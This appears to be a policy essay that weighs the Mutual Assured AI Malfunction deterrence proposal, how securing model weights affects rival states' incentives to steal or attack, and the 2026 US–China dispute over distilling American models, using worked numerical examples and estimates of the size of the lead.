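In most of the race models, a developer that has fallen behind can only cut precautions and hope to catch up. A state could also try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to do this and want to turn the threat into a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They want developers to protect model weights from terrorists without trying to make them safe from the most capable states.

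### What a rival would fear, and what it could do

The three define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A trailing state would have reason to fear it even if the leader could control it, because the leader might then dominate everyone else. An uncontrolled system might threaten everyone, including the leader's allies. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that an American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia.

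They would watch for an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors, rather than only assisting people. They think that once this began, a lead of a few months could become overwhelming.

A rival would learn of such a project mainly through espionage, which is also the first step on what Hendrycks and colleagues call an escalation ladder. The next step is covert sabotage, in which they include stealing weights. After that come open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and, at the top, threats against targets unrelated to AI. In their account, a state would start with the quiet steps and make clear that it was willing to escalate. Grouping theft with sabotage hides an important difference, because theft gives the rival a model instead of only delaying someone else's.

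IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the theory into three claims: that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, that China will therefore act to prevent this, and that the United States will then back down to avoid a world war. Someone who gave each claim a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give the whole prediction only a 34 percent chance.

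Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas a state under MAIM would strike when a rival's project began to look threatening. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Unlike in nuclear deterrence, the attacker doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat can deter even if nobody could prove who was behind the sabotage. But the threat depends on the rival's project staying vulnerable, so better security could weaken it.

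### Keeping out terrorists but not states

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend securing weights against terrorists and against insiders who might leak them for ideological reasons. They advise against also defending them against the most capable states because it would "heighten MAIM escalation risks." *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks's online summary of the paper, likewise puts "terrorist-proof security" ahead of security against superpowers.

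The paper's advice corresponds roughly to SL3 on RAND's scale, the moderate security that outside estimates already attribute to leading AI companies. Moderate security leaves a capable thief with a good chance of stealing the weights, and if MAIM's supporters are right, the danger begins when that chance disappears. This reverses the pattern in the missile debate, where defenses in the middle of the range were the most dangerous.

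The two kinds of attacker are harder to separate in a company than on a scale. An employee who plans to leak a model out of conviction looks much the same to an employer as one who works for a foreign intelligence service, and background checks and rules requiring several people to approve access hinder both. As AI makes weaker attackers more capable, a company will also need stronger defenses just to keep terrorists out. A rival government would see the defenses improve and might not believe they were meant to stop terrorists, even if that were true.

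Leaving weights vulnerable to theft by states also makes them harder to keep from terrorists, because every theft creates another copy that must be guarded. If each holder had a 5 percent chance a year of losing its copy to terrorists (an invented figure), the chance of at least one loss would be almost 10 percent with two holders and 23 percent with five. Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists is one of the three parts of Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy, and their advice on weights works against it.

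Better security may or may not blind a rival's intelligence services, depending on the measures. A limit on how fast data can leave a company's systems makes it much harder to steal a file as large as a model's weights, but it hardly hinders a spy sending out a short report on what the model can do. Cutting the network off from the outside world and vetting everyone who enters, as the draft SL5 standard requires, would make both the theft and the reporting harder.

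Strong security around the weights would also limit a rival's ability to intervene, because covert sabotage needs much the same access as theft. But it would not protect the building from a missile. A state that could no longer sabotage the project covertly could still attack it with force, and this may be the best reason to worry about very strong security.

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening AI projects against sabotage in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. They write that if a state hardened its project while refusing to negotiate or open it to scrutiny, even after rivals had started to interfere with it, those rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But a developer that has just been attacked has an obvious innocent reason to improve its defenses. The more sabotage a rival has already carried out, the less it can learn from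 the victim's hardening. A government that forgot this could take hardening provoked by its own sabotage as proof that the sabotage was justified.

### From a lost fallback to an attack

The published argument that security could push a rival into violence is mostly a single sentence. Hendrycks and Khoja write that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its best models. They offer this as an example of what could happen without MAIM and do not develop it. The full argument has several steps, each of which depends on what the trailing state believes.

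The argument starts from the idea that a state that is behind can tolerate its position if it expects to steal a copy of the leader's model when it matters. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, describes how this might suit China, which could let the Americans reach AGI first, collect the results by espionage and then use the technology more effectively. Attacking American AI companies would make no sense under such a plan, since it would damage the research that China hoped to copy. But theft works as a fallback only if the state believes that a copy would be enough. It would need the chips to run the model, and it would have to get the model before the leader had moved too far ahead.

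Next, the state sees signs that the fallback is disappearing. Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned about rumors of hardening as well as the hardening itself. But the state must believe the new defenses will stop its own spies, not just less capable ones, and moderate security gives it little reason to think so. Anthropic has said openly that no frontier developer can keep out the most capable states, and a state with an agent inside a company has even better evidence of this. The next improvement might alarm it, such as the top-level security that the SL5 Task Force aims to make available by 2028 or 2029.

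Finally, the state has to choose between carrying on, immediately stealing what it can, and attacking. An example with invented numbers shows how the choice depends on security. The state loses 100 if it is shut out and nothing if it gets a copy in time. It still loses 30 if covert sabotage succeeds, because sabotage brings only a delay and risks retaliation, and failed sabotage leaves it shut out. It loses 70 from a physical attack at every level of security, mostly because the attack could start a war. The last three columns give the state's expected loss.

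| Security around the weights | Chance that theft or covert sabotage works | Wait and steal later | Covert sabotage | Physical attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 90% | 10 | 37 | 70 |
| Moderate | 70% | 30 | 51 | 70 |
| Nearly state-proof | 10% | 90 | 93 | 70 |

When security is lax or moderate, the state does best to wait. It turns to a physical attack only when its chance of stealing the model falls below 30 percent. Covert sabotage is never its best choice here, because the access needed for sabotage would also let it steal a copy of the model, which is worth more.

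That last result would change if a copy were less useful. If the leader's advantage came mostly from its chips and its pace of research, a stolen model might remove only half of the rival's loss. Under moderate security, the rival would then lose 65 by waiting and 51 by covert sabotage. Under lax security, it would lose 55 by waiting and 37 by sabotage. A state in this position has a reason to sabotage the leader however well the leader protects its weights, so better security can't be the cause of the sabotage.

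Expected improvements in security can matter more than present ones. Suppose the state faces moderate security now, expects nearly state-proof security next year, and can steal only once, as Chinese leaders fear in *AI 2027*. The present model is less useful than next year's, so stealing it still leaves a loss of 40. If security were going to stay the same, the state would wait, since waiting leaves a loss of only 30. With the improvement coming, it tries to steal now. The theft succeeds seven times in ten, and otherwise the state falls back on a physical attack. Its average loss is 49, compared with 70 for attacking immediately. In this example, a visible plan to improve security prompts an early attempt at theft, and an attack only if that attempt fails.

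A trailing state also has less reason to attack if it can catch up through its own work. If it had an even chance of doing so when theft failed, its expected loss from waiting would be only 45 if the leader had nearly state-proof security, and it would have no reason to attack. This describes China better than Russia. Chinese developers were only months behind in 2026, and distillation, which Washington accused them of that year, offered another way to catch up without stealing weights. The exclusion argument is strongest for a state that cannot keep up by any honest means, has relied on its spies, and is powerful enough to do serious damage.

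Russia fits that description, but it also has a large nuclear arsenal. James Fearon argues in the same volume that AGI would not change the basic facts of nuclear deterrence. A state could protect its weapons from a disarming strike with decoys and random movement, and could get past a near-perfect missile shield by smuggling bombs in or sending them by undersea drone. A country with well-protected nuclear forces would therefore remain almost impossible to conquer. If Russian leaders agreed with Fearon, they might put the loss from being shut out at 60 instead of 100. The loss from waiting would then be 54 even if security were nearly state-proof, less than the 70 from an attack.

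Mueller answers that leaders' beliefs are what matter, whatever the technology can really do. He cites Japan in 1941, when desperation about the future led the country into a disastrous war, and he thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the AI race might plausibly feel the same way. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, is skeptical of MAIM but allows that China might prefer the risk of war to domination. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would tempt a state into a preventive war over AGI. According to the newsletter Import AI, it finds that the danger depends heavily on whether leaders believe in very powerful AI.

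Beijing shows little sign of such desperation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Chinese experts do not seem to think their country will soon be at a profound disadvantage. A government with that outlook has little reason to attack a rival for protecting its model weights better.

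The nearest thing to an example of an attack is probably Iran's bombing of Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. It shows that a state at war will treat data centers as targets. But the war had other causes, and Mueller had pointed out that AI facilities could be attacked in conflicts not mainly about AI. The bombing is very weak evidence about whether a state at peace would start a war because it could no longer steal a model.

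### When moderate security could reassure a rival

Moderate security might even improve a capable rival's position. Suppose five governments and several criminal groups could steal a model from a poorly defended company, and better security leaves only China able to steal it. China could still fall back on theft, and it would no longer have to worry that a terrorist group or a hostile neighbor had the same model. It would also have less reason to steal early to avoid being the only power without a copy.

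*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives some theoretical support for a common interest between rivals. In Root's most elaborate model of the race, shared dangers such as misuse and the spread of AI to more actors could create conditions for rivals to cooperate on limiting that spread. Security against terrorists is an obvious place to start, because the leader could explain some of its methods to a rival that wanted the same protection.

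The reassurance depends on the rival knowing how good its own spies are. A state with a reliable source inside a company could stay calm about a security upgrade, but one that has never tried to steal a model, or has tried and failed without knowing why, might assume it is shut out. Moderate security could therefore alarm the state least able to get past it. The company cannot easily correct either state's impression, because it doesn't know who has got in and would not want to tell a foreign government that a break-in would probably succeed.

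### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, published an early critique of MAIM in March 2025. Mazarr later restated their main objections. They doubted that the United States or China could carry out the threat, since neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also expected intelligence about a rival's progress to be too poor to justify starting a war, partly because nothing clearly marks the moment to attack.

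Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics that AI development is easy to disrupt because it depends on enormous data centers that are hard to hide or bury, chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years, and companies with lax security. They are probably right that a capable state could delay a particular project, but delaying a whole country is harder. If sabotage set the leading American company back a year and the next one was two months behind, the United States would lose two months. Mueller notes that the size and diversity of the American AI sector already make it difficult to attack effectively.

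The critics have strong support for their claim that a rival's progress is hard to observe. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* compares the problem with the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the explosion, but some senior officials in Washington still refused at first to believe that the American monopoly was over. A superintelligent system would leave no such particles. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that MAIM's supporters underestimate this difficulty. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more optimistic in the RAND and Perry World House volume. They expect breakthroughs to stay fairly visible because companies lead the field and have strong commercial reasons to publicize their achievements. But the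 models that matter most for MAIM are those that companies use internally and have not announced.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the start of an intelligence recursion is clear enough to serve as a red line. David Abecassis, another critic, objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. They answer that most projections put it at months to years. They also argue that a threat can deter without an exact trigger, since the United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. The comparison is imperfect because a blackout is obvious when it happens, whereas a government might have to guess whether a rival's researchers were still doing some of the work themselves.

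Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that so much uncertainty would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," in which each side would study the other with something close to paranoia. Suppose the two governments each review the other's progress four times a year, and each review has a 3 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the rival is making a bid for dominance. Over five years and 40 reviews, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 70 percent. A false alarm need not lead to an attack, and the escalation ladder is partly meant to let a worried state start with something milder. Hendrycks and Khoja add that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but making preventive sabotage an accepted policy could still make each false alarm more dangerous.

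Another RAND objection is that the threat might not deter. If the worst a state faces for pursuing superintelligence is the loss of its project, it gains nothing by giving the project up, since it loses the project either way. This can be put in numbers. Let success be worth 100, let *p* be the chance that sabotage stops the project, and let *c* be any further cost the saboteur imposes. The state expects 100(1 − *p*) − *pc* from going ahead and zero from stopping. It will stop only if

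*c* > 100(1 − *p*)/*p*.

With *p* at 80 percent, the further cost has to exceed 25. If better security lowers *p* to 50 percent, the cost has to exceed 100, the full value of success. So better security does weaken this kind of deterrence, and it gives the saboteur a reason to threaten something worse than sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists a sufficiently high cost as one of the conditions for deterrence, along with a clear red line and an adversary that is able and willing to act.

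Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. Its rivals could steer it toward safer methods by threatening sabotage if it uses the riskiest ones, especially an intelligence recursion. It would also have to spend money on defenses instead of research. The threat might well have these effects, but this is a much weaker claim than the original promise that no power would dare to make a bid for dominance.

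It is also doubtful that the leader could deter an attack on itself. Threatening to sabotage a trailing state's AI program in return may not deter that state. In a chess comparison Mueller uses, a state losing the race might gladly trade its rook for its opponent's queen. Threats of larger retaliation are less believable when the sabotage is small, and they are of little use if nobody knows who did it.

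Mazarr's most fundamental objection is that MAIM reverses what made nuclear deterrence stable. The Cold War powers avoided war because neither could gain by striking first, while MAIM relies on both being ready to strike first. In missile defense terms, it gives up crisis stability in the hope that nobody will start the project that would cause the crisis. Hendrycks and Khoja consider comparisons with the assumptions behind nuclear deterrence unhelpful because MAIM rests on the special features of AI. They also deny that threatening sabotage is coercive, and call it self-defense against a bid for total power. Mazarr's objection survives this reply, because even a justified threat can lead to a war that nobody wanted.

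He is confident that such crises are unlikely because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no single advance would leave a rival helpless. If he is wrong, states would face great pressure to break a pledge not to attack just when it was most needed. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot base their security on the hope that companies planning to automate AI research will fail.

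### Reassuring a state that has fallen behind

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. His strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, combines this promise with more transparency, restraint in using new capabilities, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. It also calls for hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities so that nobody could gain by attacking them, which is close to the opposite of what MAIM recommends. Frelinger and Mueller also favor a more resilient AI sector, and want to achieve it without slowing American progress.

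Mueller gives a reason to think that protecting AI facilities would not alarm other states, which is that most protective measures add little offensive power and spare capacity threatens nobody. He also admits that a state cannot maximize both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival. His argument works well for backup power supplies but less well for defenses around the weights of a model that might itself bring military power, because the trailing state is worried about the model those defenses protect.

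Deliberate vulnerability also has practical problems. The American AI sector is large, has a lot of redundancy, and is mostly privately owned, so the government could not easily keep it exposed. And as Mueller points out, vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to prevent misbehavior.

Inspections could give a trailing state some of the information it now gets from spies. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections of data centers and methods for verifying where chips are. If these worked, a company could secure its weights without leaving foreign governments to guess what it was building. Inspectors would need to know how much computing power a project used and whether people still directed the research, but they would not need a copy of the model.

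Vaynman and Volpe doubt that states would accept this. They argue that verification is easiest when military and civilian uses look different and the technology is confined to a few places. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant, for example, without learning much about a country's weapons. AI is spread through the economy and the armed forces, and its military and civilian versions can be nearly identical. An inspection thorough enough to catch cheating could therefore expose training data, algorithms and military weaknesses. They call this the "dead zone" for arms control. Keeping the largest training projects in separate facilities, away from military systems, might reduce the problem, but it would also show an attacker which sites to target.

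Their alternative is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on ways to mark military AI, for instance with distinct hardware or safety protocols. Companies might join for access to government contracts and other valuable markets. Marking could make AI weapons easier to recognize, but it would not show a trailing state whether a civilian laboratory was about to start an intelligence recursion, which is what MAIM's supporters most want to know.

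Mueller advises the leader not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its military power, because a rival's fear depends on what it expects. The government has little control over those expectations, since companies attract investors by promising enormous changes. His advice also conflicts with MAIM, whose supporters want officials to take the danger of superintelligence more seriously to make the threat of sabotage believable. Warnings meant to make Washington careful could also convince Beijing or Moscow that it is running out of time.

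A more direct remedy is to make being behind less damaging. Mueller's suggestions include technology exchange between American and Chinese companies and joint development of AI. He thinks even a multinational project without China might help if Beijing expected America's allies to restrain the project. Glaser and Fetter similarly advised Washington to accept a larger Chinese arsenal, so that China would still have something it could rely on.

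In the earlier example, a state facing nearly state-proof security expected to lose 90 by waiting and 70 by attacking. A deal that cut the loss from being shut out by a quarter would lower the expected loss from waiting to 67.5, and the state would have no reason to attack. But the state would have to be about 89 percent confident that the leader would keep the deal. If the deal cut the loss by half, 45 percent confidence would be enough.

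Mueller thinks such arrangements work best when the benefits are ongoing and depend on good behavior. Access to the leader's models over the internet would meet both conditions without handing over the weights. But the leader could cut off access at any time, and would be most tempted to do so during a confrontation, when the trailing state needed it most. Sharing the technology itself would be harder to reverse, and would give the rival more of the capability that the security was meant to protect.

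## The 2026 dispute over distillation of American models

In 2026 the US government accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale, using the models' answers to train their own models. The accusation did not involve stolen weights, so the dispute shows how a lead could shrink even if the weights stay secure.

### Six companies and an advisory

In February, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese developers of sending 16 million queries to its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of industrial-scale model distillation* (2026). That averages fewer than 700 queries per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed.

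By April the American and Chinese governments were arguing about distillation. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called American claims about AI laboratories' intellectual property "utterly groundless," according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). On July 16 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of front-end coding tests. Park (2026) reported in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted 'Covert Industrial Distillation' of Anthropic's Fable* that White House adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable and had used servers in Thailand to get around American chip controls.

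US Commerce Department officials also raised distillation with Chinese regulators that month, at meetings in Chengdu that were not public until Reuters reported them in November in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The Americans warned that some of the distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments.

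On September 8 the NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation formal in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness." The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but objected to its scale and to the use of resellers ("transfer stations") to hide who was querying the models and to get past geographic limits. They considered distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

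At least one claim in the advisory cannot be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 first came out. DeepSeek later updated both of its models, so the agencies may be wrong only about the dates. It is still a careless mistake in a document that outsiders have to take largely on trust.

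### Denial and defense

The Chinese government gave most of the responses. Moonshot had not responded to Kratsios when Park wrote, and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters in November.

On July 27, China's Ministry of Commerce called the American threats of sanctions "a typical form of AI hegemonism" in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*. It said that the accusations had no factual basis and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. In a note to its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the Georgetown University research center CSET points out the tension between the ministry's denial that Chinese companies had distilled American models and its argument that everyone did it.

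The ministry repeated this position in its September 9 reply to the advisory, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It also threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, but said Beijing was willing to discuss the problem in the planned talks between the two governments.

The charge of a double standard has some merit. Fortune (2026) reported that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. But Moonshot gives its weights away, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. Using Kimi's answers is therefore different from getting Claude's through fraudulent accounts, even if the technique is the same.

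### How much of the gap distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The documents show that distillation is common in Chinese industry, but the published examples provide less evidence about the frontier. In one example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and ended up with 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. This is a cheap way to improve an existing model, but the dataset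 is far too small to explain how a country caught up. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

Kimi K3 is a better test. Fable came out in June, so Moonshot had less than seven weeks to use its answers. The Commerce Ministry treated such close release dates as evidence against the accusation. That is reasonable for the model as a whole, since nobody trains a model of that size from scratch in a few weeks. But a developer could add Fable's answers during post-training, the late stage that refines what the model has already learned. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged the model "somewhat distilled," with its post-training closer to the American frontier than its earlier training. This is roughly what one would expect if both sides were partly right.

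The disagreement affects what Washington should expect from a crackdown. Suppose Chinese developers were 12 months behind two years ago and are 6 months behind now. If distillation explains five of the six months they gained, stopping it might eventually return the lead to 11 months. If it explains only two, the lead would return to 8. An official who believed the first when the second was true would plan around three months that did not exist. (The numbers are invented.)

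### Copying without the weights

Securing a model's weights does little to prevent distillation, which uses text that the company's own product sends to users. A billion tokens of English text take up roughly 4 gigabytes, one five-hundredth the size of a 2-terabyte model. A developer could keep every copy of its weights safe for years and still lose some of its lead, so the absence of theft does not show that the lead is intact.

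In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China could absorb much of it overnight through distillation, stolen weights or copied research secrets. "Overnight" describes theft better than distillation, which takes time and reproduces only some of the original model's abilities.

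Kimi K3's uneven results show how much distillation can leave behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, found it well below the latest frontier models at cyberattacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain the weakness. A distiller can learn only from the answers a model will give, and Fable is a reduced version of Mythos, which Anthropic had made available only to government and selected cybersecurity customers. A thief who took Mythos's weights would have had the full model. The security around those weights therefore still protected something valuable, even if Moonshot copied Fable as extensively as the American government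 says.

This kind of misreading is also easier to correct than one caused by a secret theft. Chinese developers release their models, often with the weights, and anyone can test them, so the owner finds out how far its lead has shrunk within weeks of the next release. The owner cannot run this check on models that Chinese developers or the Chinese military do not release.

Errors about how the American lead would change if American companies slowed down are harder to detect. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divide Chinese capability into what Chinese developers achieve with their own talent, data and chips, and what they derive from the United States through distillation, espionage, smuggled chips and similar routes. Two rivals could both be six months behind, but during an American pause, one that worked mostly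 alone would keep advancing, while one that depended on answers from American models would run short of new material.

Parrack thinks the more dependable American advantage is in computing power, where he puts the ratio at about nine to one. Computing power can't be copied through distillation. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. At that rate, an American company that had lost its whole lead could do in a year what would take its rival nearly 23 months, putting it almost 11 months ahead again at the rival's pace. Distillation would reduce that new lead too, but a company with an insecure lead might still be in a strong position because of its computing power.

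### From a couple of weeks to nine months

Estimates of the American lead over China varied widely in 2026. CAISI, the US government's testing center, evaluated DeepSeek V4 in April and found it eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. After Kimi K3 appeared, the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* gave a much shorter estimate, quoting a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI." In September, Volz and Metz (2026) reported the general view of Western experts in a New York Times article, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper, expressed the gap as a percentage.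 Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expected the gap to grow under export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

| When | Estimate | Gap | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | CAISI, in Digital Watch | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4, all tests combined |
| June | David Sacks, in Axios | 6 to 9 months | The American lead overall |
| June | Stanford's AI Index, in Axios | Largely erased | Quality of models |
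| July | thezvi | At least 4 months, probably 6 | Kimi K3 overall |
| After Kimi K3's release | Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce | A couple of weeks | Kimi K3 |
| By summer | UK AISI, in The Decoder | 4 to 7 months | Open models |
| September | Western experts, in Volz and Metz | About 6 months | Leading models |
| October | China Daily | About 3 percent | Performance of top models |
| October | Parrack | A few months | Research and development |
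| November | Ahmed | Up to 9 months | How far Chinese models may fall behind |

Developers' own estimates, including the six to nine months given by Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra, fall within this range. Moonshot had an incentive to promote Kimi K3, but its announcement said the model had "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

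Much of the spread in estimates comes from measuring different things. A model can lead in front-end coding and be far behind in cyberattacks, as Kimi K3 was. A percentage gap is also hard to convert into months, because the result depends on how fast scores are rising. Suppose the best American score on a test is 66 and a Chinese model scores 3 percent, or about 2 points, lower. If the best score has been rising by 6 points a year, the Chinese model is four months behind. If the test is nearly exhausted and the best score is rising by 1 point a year, the model is two years behind. Gaps in months are also hard to compare over time. Thezvi wrote that Chinese models were fewer months behind than before, "but the months are denser now," because more progress fits into each one.

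Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that before Kimi K3, American AI leaders and policymakers "took comfort" in estimates that the United States led by six to 12 months. The model certainly surprised them, but most later estimates still put the lead at around four to seven months. The earlier estimates were therefore a little high, and the claim that the lead had vanished was even less accurate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took the cyber results as confirmation that the United States was still ahead, and on that evidence he was right.

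Other officials sounded worried. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that such fears exaggerate Chinese capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead of them in long-range missiles, although it was in fact behind. An owner that underestimates its lead may race harder than it needs to. This is also dangerous, but the missile defense argument predicts the opposite error.

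The estimates in the table come mostly from testing models or from general impressions of the competition, and none is based on how well American companies guard their weights. The dispute therefore shows that the owner of well-guarded weights could misjudge its lead, but it gives little reason to think that guarding weights caused anyone to make that mistake in 2026.

### Chips, accounts and weights

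Chinese statements about exclusion are easy to find, but almost none bear on weight security, because they are about two other things.

One is access to the models. In its September reply, the Commerce Ministry complained that some American companies impose "broad geographic restrictions" on their customers, and that Washington was turning AI resources that should be open to all into the property of a few companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports a similar complaint from Liu Wei, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who said Washington was raising barriers to keep its lead. The article adds that the US government had temporarily curbed foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. That restriction also applied to America's allies.

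The other grievance concerns chips. The ministry accused Washington of seeking a "monopoly on computing power," and in June it had objected separately to limits on the semiconductors needed for advanced AI, as the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. This grievance is older than the one over distillation and will probably outlast it. Washington announced further restrictions on November 16, two days before a summit in Shenzhen that both presidents were expected to attend.

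Neither the Commerce Ministry's two statements nor the Foreign Ministry's reply to the advisory mentions the security around weights. In that reply, spokesperson Mao Ning credited Chinese progress to self-reliance and asked Washington to "stop leveling false allegations" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026). Liu's remarks are about access to resources in general.

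This silence is only weak evidence that Chinese leaders do not feel shut out by weight security, because a government that denies stealing from American companies can hardly complain that theft has become harder. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Chinese leaders feel shut out. If leaders who felt that way would say so publicly only one time in ten, and others never would, their silence should lower the estimate only to about 28 percent. Chinese leaders would also be expected to stay silent if their intelligence services thought they could still get in. Still, the complaints they have made are not evidence that weight security has alarmed Beijing.

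The same statements also express confidence. The Commerce Ministry said in July that some Chinese models already led in certain capabilities, and China Daily called the 3 percent gap the smallest on record. Chen and Li reported that Chinese models had been used more than American ones for 19 weeks in a row on OpenRouter, a service that tracks use of many companies' models. Much of this is propaganda, but a government trying to build a case for desperate measures would not normally boast that it was catching up. Beijing's private answer in Chengdu was also milder than its public ones, according to the US official.

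American efforts to stop distillation could give the complaint about access more substance. The advisory recommends that companies look for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Francis (2026), the head of an American AI company, went further in Palladium Magazine, asking whether the next Anthropic model should be sold at all if foreign developers can distill any model on public sale. He suggested that the government could pay for the most capable models and reserve them for itself and its partners, while the public got weaker ones. That would protect the lead against distillation far better than securing the weights would. It would also shut out Chinese developers, along with nearly everyone else, and Beijing could see this and object to it without admitting to theft.
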